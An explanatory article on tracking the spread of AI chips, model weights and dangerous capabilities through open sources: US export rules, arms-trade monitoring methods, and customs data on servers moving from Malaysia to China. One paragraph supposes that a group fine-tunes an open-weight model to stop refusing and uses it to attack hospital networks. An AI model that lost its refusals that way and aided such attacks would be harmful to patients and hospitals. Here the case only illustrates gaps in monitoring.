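# Open source monitoring of the proliferation of dangerous AI capabilities

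## What would have to be monitored, and what counts as open source?

Open source monitoring of AI proliferation is the attempt to track the spread of advanced AI chips, AI models and the models' dangerous abilities, using information that anyone can lawfully obtain. The word proliferation comes from nuclear and arms control, where it means the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to more holders. Researchers outside government have for decades used newspapers, trade records and photographs to track arms deliveries. Since October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, a smaller group has tried to do something similar for AI.

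Open source monitors mostly count chips. Chips are physical and expensive, few companies make them, and US law restricts where they may go. The underlying worry is what people could do with them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, connects the latest US rules to fears about AI being used for hacking and designing biological weapons. A country's stock of chips is only a rough guide to these dangers, because chips are one of several things that can spread.

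### Chips, rented chips, weights and abilities

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time, which make up most of the computation in training and running an AI model. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. Buyers usually buy these chips already installed in servers, which are computers that often hold eight AI chips each along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. They install the servers in data centres by the hundred or the thousand. Smugglers, too, usually move servers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive telling a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

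A chip can be in only one place at a time, so an outsider who knows roughly how many chips Nvidia has sold can try to account for all of them, and learns something if a large number are missing from the count.

That logic fails when chips are rented. Cloud providers own servers and sell time on them over a network, often to customers in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, acknowledges the same gap. The shipment of chips to a data centre in a third country may be visible and lawful, but the rental contract is private.

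Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal that a copy had been made. Nor can production records be used to work out the maximum number of copies.

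Dangerous capabilities can spread with or without a model's weights. A subscriber to someone else's model can use its abilities while the account stays open. A developer can also pass on some of a model's abilities by training a new model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

Suppose five people in a country under a US arms embargo want to break into hospital networks. They download a model whose developer has put the weights online, train it a little further so that it no longer refuses such requests, and run it on a server rented by the hour from a cloud provider in a third country. Within a week they have a new ability. They have bought no chips, and no customs office has recorded anything. The website that hosted the file may keep a log of the download and the cloud provider has an invoice, but outsiders see neither. Someone tracking the group's chip holdings would correctly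 count zero but miss that the group had gained this ability.

Chip counts also overstate the danger, since most chips do harmless work. They are a better guide to who could train a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips, than to who could misuse an existing one.

Chips also differ so much in power that a plain count is of little use. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations per second. The H100, announced in 2022, peaks at nearly 2,000 trillion of these operations a second. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, peaks at about 300 trillion, so it counts as roughly 0.15 H100e. The newer H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but still counts as exactly 1, because the unit leaves memory out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of the research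 institute's studies, includes an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The number of physical chips could be higher or lower, depending on which models were smuggled.

### What makes a source open

In monitoring, a source is open if anyone can lawfully obtain it, free or for a fee. The term comes from intelligence work, where analysts used it for newspapers and radio broadcasts, as opposed to intercepted messages and informers. Open sources include customs statistics, company registers, court filings, public tenders and job advertisements. They also include satellite images and commercial shipping databases, some of which cost more than a student or a small newsroom can afford. Licence applications in government files and cloud providers' customer lists are not open sources.

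Journalism is a borderline case because a published article is an open source even if the reporter's confidential informant is not. Anyone who relies on the article has to trust an informant they cannot question.

"Open source" means something different in software, where it describes programs whose developers publish the code and let others use, change and redistribute it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, though its training data is often not released. Many people also call these models "open source", which is confusing here because a researcher can use open sources to study a model whose weights are secret. The release of an open-weight model is very easy to monitor, since the developer announces it, but it is not easy to monitor what happens to the copies afterwards.

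### Who does the watching

Research institutes do much of the counting. Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI chip imports that combines customs records with figures on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026 it also published an estimate of the capacity of a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia.

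Investigative non-profits tend to work on one network at a time. C4ADS, in Washington, traces sanctions evaders and arms traffickers through company registers and trade records, and the same methods suit a chain of shell companies that deals in servers. Journalists can get information that is not in records by asking a trader for a price or persuading an employee to talk. Many non-profits and journalists buy shipping documents, vessel positions and satellite images from commercial data firms, which sell to anyone who pays.

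Governments and chip makers know much more, but publish little of it. BIS reads the licence applications. Nvidia knows its direct customers and can sometimes track a chip after the sale. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt software that can track processors for government audits. But Nvidia also earns money on chips that are later diverted, so outsiders need to check its account. Mollman reports that at the December hearing Nvidia's chief executive conceded that smuggling was happening and maintained that the company had complied with the rules. Both can be true, since a distributor may buy chips lawfully and then resell them unlawfully.

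Agreement between sources can be weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all rely on the same investigation. For example, a prosecutor files an indictment in a smuggling case, a newspaper reports it, and an institute adds the newspaper story to a dataset.

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending goods, software or know-how on a control list abroad. US regulators decide which AI chips to control largely by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800.

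A company that wants to export a controlled chip must apply to BIS for a licence and identify both the consignee, who receives the goods, and the end user. If the application falls under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal and are unlikely to grant a licence. Under case-by-case review, they decide based on the facts of each application.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the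 United States. The exporter must also give the Bureau information about the buyer and its remote users, which outside monitors would find useful but don't have.

US export rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A re-export (a shipment from one foreign country to another) or an in-country transfer (a change of hands within a single foreign country) can require a US licence even when no American takes part. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US can control a processor shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

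Export restrictions depend on a chip's route as well as its type. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 that goes from the United States to a buyer in China gets case-by-case review. The same chip faces a presumption of denial if it goes to China from Singapore, or if it goes from the United States to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. A Chinese company's head office can therefore have an easier legal path to an H200 than its foreign subsidiary.

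Most of these rules apply to Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. According to Johnson, D:5 has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

BIS restricts exports to individual buyers as well as to countries. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send them the items their listing covers, including goods that would otherwise need none. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. The list is public and includes aliases and addresses, so anyone can check a buyer against it in minutes, but a buyer who has just registered a new company under a new name will pass that check.

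Some controls depend on what the exporter knew. According to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the license requirement covering Chinese-owned companies outside China originally applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" that the chips were going to such a company. BIS now enforces it under a strict liability provision, so the exporter's knowledge makes no difference. This helps outside investigators, who can sometimes establish from public records who owns a data centre in Malaysia and what is inside it, but can rarely find out what the exporter knew.

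### US chip controls since October 2022

Whether a shipment counts as diversion, meaning redirection to a user or country that the law does not allow, depends on its date. An exporter could lawfully send H20 chips to China without a licence in March 2025 and could not in May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the controls as expanding since October 2022 "in fits and starts", and the sequence bears that out:

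- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send China the most powerful AI chips, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones. From 17 November the rules also cover companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, wherever the company itself is.
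- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also controls the weights of certain models.
- April 2025: The Trump administration tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The administration reverses course on the H20 and says it will grant the licences.
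- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.
- May 2026: BIS confirms in guidance that the 2023 requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent still applies worldwide.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to chips in data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to such companies, requires licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

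The May 2026 step complicates any attempt to sort past shipments into legal and illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) because companies had asked whether the headquarters requirement had survived the decision of May 2025, and the bureau confirmed that it had. Some exporters may therefore have shipped chips to Chinese-owned companies in South-East Asia believing that they needed no licence. The guidance also lets bona fide data centre operators keep using the chips they have "until further notice". An outsider who finds restricted chips in a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia has reason to investigate, but has not yet shown that the operator is breaking the law.

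The November 2026 repeal removed the separate category for model weights from US export rules. That category was the only control written specifically for weights, which are easier to copy than hardware. The government still restricts the hardware and now also restricts its large-scale rental. Researchers who search official documents for "artificial intelligence" can miss BIS's announcement of the November rule, because it refers to "super intelligence" chips.

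Congress may change the rules again soon. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, one of the three measures would bar sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would restrict chipmaking equipment. The third and most relevant to monitoring, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

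## How do arms trackers find out who sent what to whom?

Arms trackers rely on three main methods. Researchers compile lists of deals from published sources, governments report on their own imports and exports, and field investigators examine weapons recovered in war zones and ask manufacturers where the parts went. Lists and government reports work best for large weapons that one state openly sells to another. Field investigators can follow small parts bought through middlemen, so their work more closely resembles a search for smuggled chips.

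### SIPRI's register of arms deals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps a free database of arms transfers since 1950, which its staff compile only from open sources. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* lists newspapers, company press releases and annual reports, defence budgets, parliamentary records, television broadcasts, blogs and discussion forums. The staff most often use military periodicals such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*, newspapers and official publications.

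Arms trackers record a deal once they have verified reliable information that the buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. Each entry lists the supplier, recipient, weapon, number ordered, year of the order, years of delivery and number delivered. A comments field holds anything else known about the deal, such as its price or whether the weapons were military aid.

Sources often disagree about dates, quantities and even the type of weapon. SIPRI's staff then make a cautious estimate and put brackets around any year or number they are unsure of. If they know that a delivery took place but cannot confidently identify the supplier or recipient, they enter that party as "unknown". Someone tracking chips could do the same for a shipment that demonstrably left Taiwan and then disappeared. When new information turns up, SIPRI corrects old entries, however far back they go.

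In an interview with Maureen Quinn of the International Peace Institute in about 2012, Paul Holtom, then the head of SIPRI's arms transfers programme, said that SIPRI very rarely published information from only one source. His team looked for independent sources, often one from the supplier's side and one from the recipient's, and kept a lot of doubtful material out of the public database. Holtom accepted that this caution might lead to undercounting. The undercount is probably worse for some countries than for others. Holtom thought, for example, that Israel exported more than SIPRI's figures showed.

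SIPRI covers only what it calls major weapons, because there is too little public information to track everything else. It defines them largely by size. It includes artillery with a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, most ships of at least 100 tonnes and most drones with a loaded weight of at least 150 kilograms. It also includes a few large components, such as aircraft engines and long-range radars. It excludes small arms, ammunition, trucks, repair services, technology transfers and nearly all other components. SIPRI would therefore record the sale of a guided missile but not the sale of the microchips inside it.

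SIPRI's database also leaves out captured weapons and weapons delivered illegally, without proper government authorisation. It measures what governments and armed groups deliberately supply to one another. A register of AI chips that followed the same rules would exclude most smuggling.

SIPRI also counts weapons that the buyer's own industry makes under a foreign licence, so a finished weapon does not have to cross a border. It includes loans and leases of at least three months too. In 2025 Australia received two howitzers that a South Korean company had licensed for production in Australia, and SIPRI recorded them as a transfer. SIPRI can track these deals because governments and companies usually announce such contracts, but a company that rents AI chips abroad for three months has no reason to announce it.

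SIPRI totals deliveries of weapons as different as howitzers and fighter jets by converting them into its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which reflects production costs and military characteristics rather than the prices paid. On that measure, SIPRI (2026) found that the United States supplied 42% of the world's arms exports in 2021–25. Ukraine was the largest recipient, with 9.7% of imports, up from 0.1% in the previous five years.

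### What governments report about themselves

UN members set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, hoping that openness would give warning of dangerous build-ups. Every year the UN asks governments to voluntarily report their imports and exports in seven categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. It also asks about small arms.

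The World Peace Foundation's *How big is the International Arms Trade* (2018) pointed out that the categories omit military electronics, including sensors, communications equipment and computers. The current list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) still has no category for them, which matters for anyone thinking about AI.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally obliges its 118 members to report their arms exports and imports, including small arms, by 31 May each year. A member can choose to share its report only with the treaty's secretariat and the other members, and can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

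The number of governments reporting to the UN Register fell from 124 for 2001 to about 40 for 2021, according to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022). *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that 40 would be the lowest total in the Register's history.

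The collapse was less serious than it looks, because many of the missing reports had been empty. In 2000–03, according to Holtom and colleagues, 59% of submissions were "nil returns", in which a government declares that it has nothing to report. By 2020 the share was 10%. Those shares imply that the number of reports listing any transfers fell from roughly 50 a year to roughly 35. Because the big exporters also kept reporting, the Register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, according to an estimate cited by UNODA.

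The number of reports has since partly recovered. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, a presentation for the treaty's secretariat, counts 72 Register reports on transfers made in 2025, as of late August 2026. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, had counted 68 at a slightly later point in the previous year. Part of the recovery is clerical, because treaty members have been able since 2021 to tick a box that lets the UN reuse their treaty report for the Register. The secretariat passed on 41 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025 in this way.

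The table below gives Nijs's figures for the treaty itself. The two middle columns show reports received as a share of reports due, and the last column shows confidential reports as a share of reports received.

| Year of transfers | Received by the next annual conference | Received by August 2026 | Kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
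| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

Comparing 87% for 2015 with 61% for 2025 exaggerates the decline, because governments have had ten years to submit late reports for 2015. Measured at the same stage of each cycle, the reporting rate fell from 72% to 54% and has since partly recovered. Much of the shortfall comes from members that have never reported. Stohl and Bramlett counted 23 of these in October 2025, 17 of them least developed countries or small island states. Of the 53 members that reported for 2015, 44 had already reported for 2024.

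Of the 115 governments that owed a report for 2025, 70 filed one, and 30% of those reports are confidential, so the public can read about 49. The Register fills some of the gap. Stohl and Bramlett identified ten states, including China and Brazil, that filed confidential treaty reports for 2024 but gave the Register public data on the same year's transfers.

A public report can still be of little use. The ATT Monitor, a civil society project, checks whether each treaty report is public, separates types of weapon, names the trading partners, distinguishes authorised transfers from actual ones, and gives a number or a value. At the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), its researchers said that only 26 members, or 23%, had met all five criteria for 2024, the lowest level they had recorded. Almost half of the reports had met them in 2015. Control Arms'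 *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement to the treaty's annual conference, mentions some improvement on 2023, with more members separating weapon types and distinguishing authorisations from deliveries. The optimists are therefore right about the number of reports, at least since 2021, but most reports still lack detail, as the pessimists say.

China and Russia have always given the Register only totals. Holtom and colleagues note that Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type. Belarus, by contrast, reported delivering four MiG-29 fighters to Serbia that year. Governments that are usually more open have become secretive about arms for Ukraine. Stohl and Bramlett found that Poland's report for 2024 left out its donations to Ukraine and that the Netherlands withheld the number of F-16 fighters it had sent. Researchers who relied on these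 reports alone would badly underestimate arms transfers to Ukraine, which SIPRI, using the press as well, ranks as the world's largest recipient.

Exporters' reports are also hard to check against importers' reports. In the public treaty reports for 2024, the ATT Monitor's researchers counted about 500,000 exported major weapons and only about 30,000 imported ones, because many of the largest importers have not joined the treaty. Trackers can also miss weapons produced under licence in the buyer's country. UNIDIR explains that governments do not report these as international transfers, since no complete weapon crosses a border.

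Even so, a government's own report can help expose a diversion. Ukraine told the Register that it had delivered tanks and artillery to Kenya in 2007. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian arms, supposedly for Kenya. Journalists and arms specialists then established that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Ukraine's report gave the official destination, which investigators could compare with where the weapons ended up.

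### Tracing the parts of recovered weapons

Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation founded in 2011, go to war zones, examine used or captured weapons, and trace them back towards the factory. They have worked with the authorities in Ukraine since 2018, and the case has become the best-documented example of how sanctioned governments obtain Western electronics.

The investigators photograph each weapon and its parts, record the date and location, and interview the forces who hold it. They copy every marking, including those on the circuit boards inside. Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) explains that they do not base investigations on pictures from social media because the origin of such pictures is hard to verify and they often don't show the markings needed for a trace.

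The investigators then send the manufacturer a trace request, which contains the markings, the photographs and the circumstances of the find. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research described the procedure in a briefing reported by WTTL, a trade newsletter. The company has 28 days to respond. The two sides agree on how the investigators may use the answer. For instance, the company can ask them not to name its distributors in public. The investigators write up their findings, and the company has another 28 days to correct them. If the company names a distributor, the investigators can send that distributor a request as well.

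*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with Conflict Armament Research, reports more than 1,500 trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025. In one case, investigators found a European signal relay in a North Korean missile in December 2024 and had traced it by January. The report describes good cooperation from manufacturers but does not give an average response time or the share of requests they answered, so it is hard to judge how often a trace fails.

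By September 2022, the investigators had identified 144 non-Russian manufacturers and more than 650 component models in Russian equipment. By April 2025, according to Hayes, they had recorded well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, with the marks of about 300 companies. They had by then examined many more weapons, and from three countries instead of one, so the increase does not show that Russia came to depend on more foreign suppliers.

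American companies' marks appeared on a third of the components in Russian missiles and drones, and on 48% of those in Iranian drones and in North Korean missiles. In a sample of 3,211 components from Russian weapons, about 53% of those in missiles were foreign and 36% were Russian, while about 68% of those in drones were foreign and 7% were Russian. The investigators could not determine the origin of the rest. One North Korean missile contained more than 290 components, all foreign.

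Date marks on components help investigators see the effects of sanctions. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024, 29% of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90% of those made in 2023. Russia had apparently replaced many foreign parts in this missile, but it had not managed to do so in its mass-produced Iranian Shahed-type attack drones. Investigators identified the brands of more than 1,400 components from 20 of these drones, and all but 15 of the components were foreign.

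Physical inspection can also correct popular claims. Russia was buying ordinary commercial components through ordinary distributors, but in May 2022 the US commerce secretary told senators that it was stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for missile parts. Politicians and journalists widely repeated the claim, though Hayes reports that no evidence directly supports it.

A trace of two components from North Korean missiles shows how far the method can reach. Investigators found the components in the wreckage of missiles used against Ukraine in 2024. The maker, an unnamed European company, confirmed that it had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong, one in December 2017 and the other in April 2021. The investigators then identified three wholesalers in China further along the supply chain. One had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009, and another was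 a listed customer for components found in both March and September 2024. The investigators could not trace the parts from there to the North Korean factory. Their findings came three to seven years after the maker sold the parts.

A component's marks provide limited information about its source. Manufacturers make millions of some components without individual serial numbers, so a trace may narrow the source only to a production batch. Sometimes the batch is enough to identify the recipient. A Japanese part in a Shahed drone in Ukraine came from the same batch as parts that UN experts had found in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, and the maker had sent the whole batch to one company in Hong Kong. Other components turned out to be counterfeits, and a genuine chip may carry the brand of a company that designed it but had it made in another country.

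Hayes found no evidence that the manufacturers had knowingly supplied the weapons programmes or, since the sanctions took effect, exported such parts directly to them. Diversion usually happened further down the supply chain, where the manufacturer could no longer see who was buying. But many separate traces led back to the same few large distributors. A monitor who finds one of these shared suppliers can learn about many supply chains at once, including some that no one has traced.

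The investigators see only part of what Ukraine recovers, and much of it is badly damaged, so their percentages describe the weapons they could examine rather than Russian arms production as a whole. They supplement the physical evidence with commercial trade records. After finding the same satellite navigation unit in several Russian missiles, they identified its maker, KB Navis, and looked up the company's imports. Its purchases from Europe had stopped immediately after the invasion, while its trade with a company in China had risen sharply.

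### What these methods need in order to work

None of the three methods would work equally well on every kind of item. Their record suggests seven questions to ask before applying them to something new, such as an AI chip:

- Are there few enough to list? SIPRI can record the six F-15 fighters that the United States delivered to Qatar in 2025 as a single deal. Nobody could do the same for every transistor, and AI chips are closer to transistors in this respect: Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China alone runs to hundreds of thousands of H100e.
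- Can outsiders see them? Warships and aircraft spend their working lives in the open. A chip sits inside a server, inside a building.
- Do they carry marks that last? A serial number identifies a single item, a batch number identifies a group, and a model number alone says little about the buyer. AI servers do have serial numbers, though someone has to get close enough to read them.
- Is delivery slow? Years can pass between an order for fighters and the last delivery, which leaves time to find a second source. A trader can fly a pallet of servers to another country overnight.
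- Does the buyer want people to know? Air forces like to show off new jets. The buyer of smuggled chips has every reason to keep quiet.
- Will the maker answer questions? Tracing depends on it, and manufacturers have cooperated partly because Conflict Armament Research lets them control what it publishes.
- Will an investigator ever get hold of one? This condition is easy to overlook because war meets it so reliably. A missile that strikes Kharkiv leaves circuit boards on the ground. Apart from the small AI processors on board some recovered drones, AI chips stay in data centres, and their owners decide who comes in.

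## What do customs statistics show about where AI chips go?

Investigators can rarely examine AI chips in person, but they can look for signs of them in customs statistics. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, and most of the buyers are elsewhere. Importers are supposed to declare chips and servers to customs, and governments publish monthly totals of these declarations. Many of the totals are publicly available in UN Comtrade, a United Nations database. They show the type of goods, their value and the two countries involved, but not the companies.

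### How a server gets its customs code

The importer or its broker chooses a code that describes the goods and enters it on a declaration, along with the goods' value, quantity and country of origin. Customs officers use the code to work out the duty. They open only a small share of shipments, so the statistics depend heavily on what traders declare.

The codes come from the Harmonized System, a list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains and more than 200 countries and territories use. The first six digits mean the same thing in all of them. For example, 8471 covers computers, and 8471.50 covers computer processing units, including most servers. Each country can add its own digits after these, so researchers can directly compare countries only on the first six.

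AI hardware can fall under at least four of these codes, depending on how far a factory has assembled it:

| Code | Category | AI goods in it | Other goods in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Processors for phones and cars |
| 8473.30 | Parts for computers | Some boards carrying AI chips | Motherboards and cases |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some AI accelerator cards | Graphics cards for gaming |
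| 8471.50 | Processing units | Most AI servers | Ordinary servers |

None of the four codes isolates AI chips, because the Harmonized System sorts goods by type, not computing speed. US export controls depend on a chip's total processing performance, which a six-digit code does not record. A server with eight H100s can have the same code as one that runs a company's payroll. The current edition of the Harmonized System took effect in January 2022, nine months before the first US controls on AI chips.

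World Trade Atlas, an online guide to trade data, therefore warns that its "AI-related" figures cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The total also depends heavily on the choice of code. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 as a proxy for AI chips and 8471.80 as a proxy for servers, and reports 2023 world imports of $304 billion and $35 billion respectively. The first figure includes many chips unrelated to AI, and the second leaves out servers that importers declared under 8471.50. Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) reports that the United States alone imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Trade had grown enormously since 2023, but a count based only on 8471.80 would have missed most of that growth.

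A government can define advanced chips more narrowly. According to Hsiao, the United States has charged a 25% duty on a narrow band of them since January 2026, though it exempts those imported for use in American data centres. The American definition doesn't help track trade between Malaysia and China.

Chips also drop out of the chip statistics once they are built into other products. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that US chip trade with Taiwan is roughly balanced, even though Americans buy so many chips from TSMC. This is partly because many of those chips arrive inside computers and phones, which are recorded under other customs codes.

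Researchers can partly get around this by dividing a shipment's value by the number of machines. In October 2026, Malaysian customs announced that they had intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that there were 30 servers, which works out to about $407,000 each. An ordinary server might cost $10,000. If the average price of a country's imported servers rises from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands, AI servers probably account for much of the trade.

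### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan shipped $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. Lennart Heim, who studies AI and computing power, had spotted the figures in Taiwanese government data. The April figure was higher still, and TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), relaying a social media post about official Taiwanese data, put the total for January to April at $6.45 billion.

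TrendForce described these goods as GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, while Tom's Hardware described the March shipments as computer systems. The two figures may come from different categories, and either category could include equipment without AI chips. Still, ordinary office computers are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

The fear was that the servers were going on to China. The United States had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025) in March, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted to be sure servers reached the right place and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

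But Malaysia was also building data centres very quickly. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025) put their capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts in June 2025, with another 3 gigawatts under development. As a rough calculation, $6.45 billion buys about 16,000 servers at $400,000 each. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so together they would need around 160 megawatts, or perhaps 200 with cooling. Much of the existing capacity was already in use, but the new buildings would have had ample room for the imported servers.

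Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May 2025 and the Trump administration had not yet dropped it. Malaysia also has server factories. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has been assembling server racks in the southern state of Johor since 2023. At the end of 2024, the American company Super Micro began shipping from a new plant there that can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of Taiwan's exports may have gone into machines that these factories then sold abroad.

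The jump could therefore reflect a data centre boom, stockpiling, factory orders, diversion or some combination of these. It was a good reason to look more closely at Malaysia, but researchers also needed to know what was leaving the country to work out where the servers ended up.

### The gap between Malaysia's records and China's

Most international trade appears in two sets of books, the exporting country's and the importing country's. Mirror statistics are a comparison of the two. A researcher would typically:

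1. Choose two countries, a period and a set of six-digit codes.
2. Look up what the first country recorded as exports to the second, and what the second recorded as imports from the first.
3. Convert both figures to one currency and deduct freight and insurance from the import figure, since most countries include those costs in imports but not in exports.
4. Subtract one figure from the other.
5. Compare the gap with the usual gap between the same countries, in earlier years or for similar goods.
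6. Check whether innocent causes could explain what is left.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

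The direction of the gap fits smuggling. The main ban was American, so a Chinese importer usually risked less by declaring a server than the exporter did. An exporter in Malaysia who sent restricted chips to China without a licence was breaking US re-export rules, and from the second half of 2025 Malaysia required its own permits as well. An exporter could avoid questions by leaving the servers off the declaration or calling them something else. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which 30 servers due to leave for another Asian country had been falsely declared as electric components. If such a shipment reached a Chinese importer who declared it accurately, China would record an import of servers that Malaysia had recorded as an export of electric components.

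The method can only find trade that somebody declared properly in at least one country. If a smuggler lies to customs in both the exporting and importing countries, there is no gap between the two countries' server figures.

The $3.2 billion might represent about 64,000 AI chips. This illustrative figure assumes the server price from the October case and eight chips per server, or about $50,000 per chip including its share of the server. If the chips were all H100s, they would equal about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025.

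The number of chips depends heavily on the price per server. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports an earlier seizure of 72 servers in June 2026, worth $12.93 million, or only about $180,000 each. At that price, again with eight chips per server, the gap would represent more than 140,000 chips. But some of the missing $3.2 billion may have paid for servers with no restricted chips, which would lower the number.

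### Could the gap be innocent?

Two common innocent explanations, shipping costs and shipping delays, are far too small to account for the gap. Freight and insurance typically add a few per cent to the value of imported goods, but to explain this gap they would have had to cost more than five times the value of Malaysia's recorded exports. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are counted in different years, but a two-week delay would shift only about 2% of a steady trade over two years.

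Misclassification could matter much more. A Malaysian exporter might honestly describe a half-finished server as computer parts, under 8473.30, while the Chinese importer calls it a processing unit, under 8471.50. A researcher can test for this by adding the neighbouring codes to both countries' figures and seeing whether the gap closes. The test cannot distinguish an honest disagreement from a deliberate lie about the same goods. It also becomes less sensitive as more codes are added. Malaysia exports many billions of dollars of ordinary chips, so once the comparison includes them, a small percentage error could hide the whole $3.2 billion.

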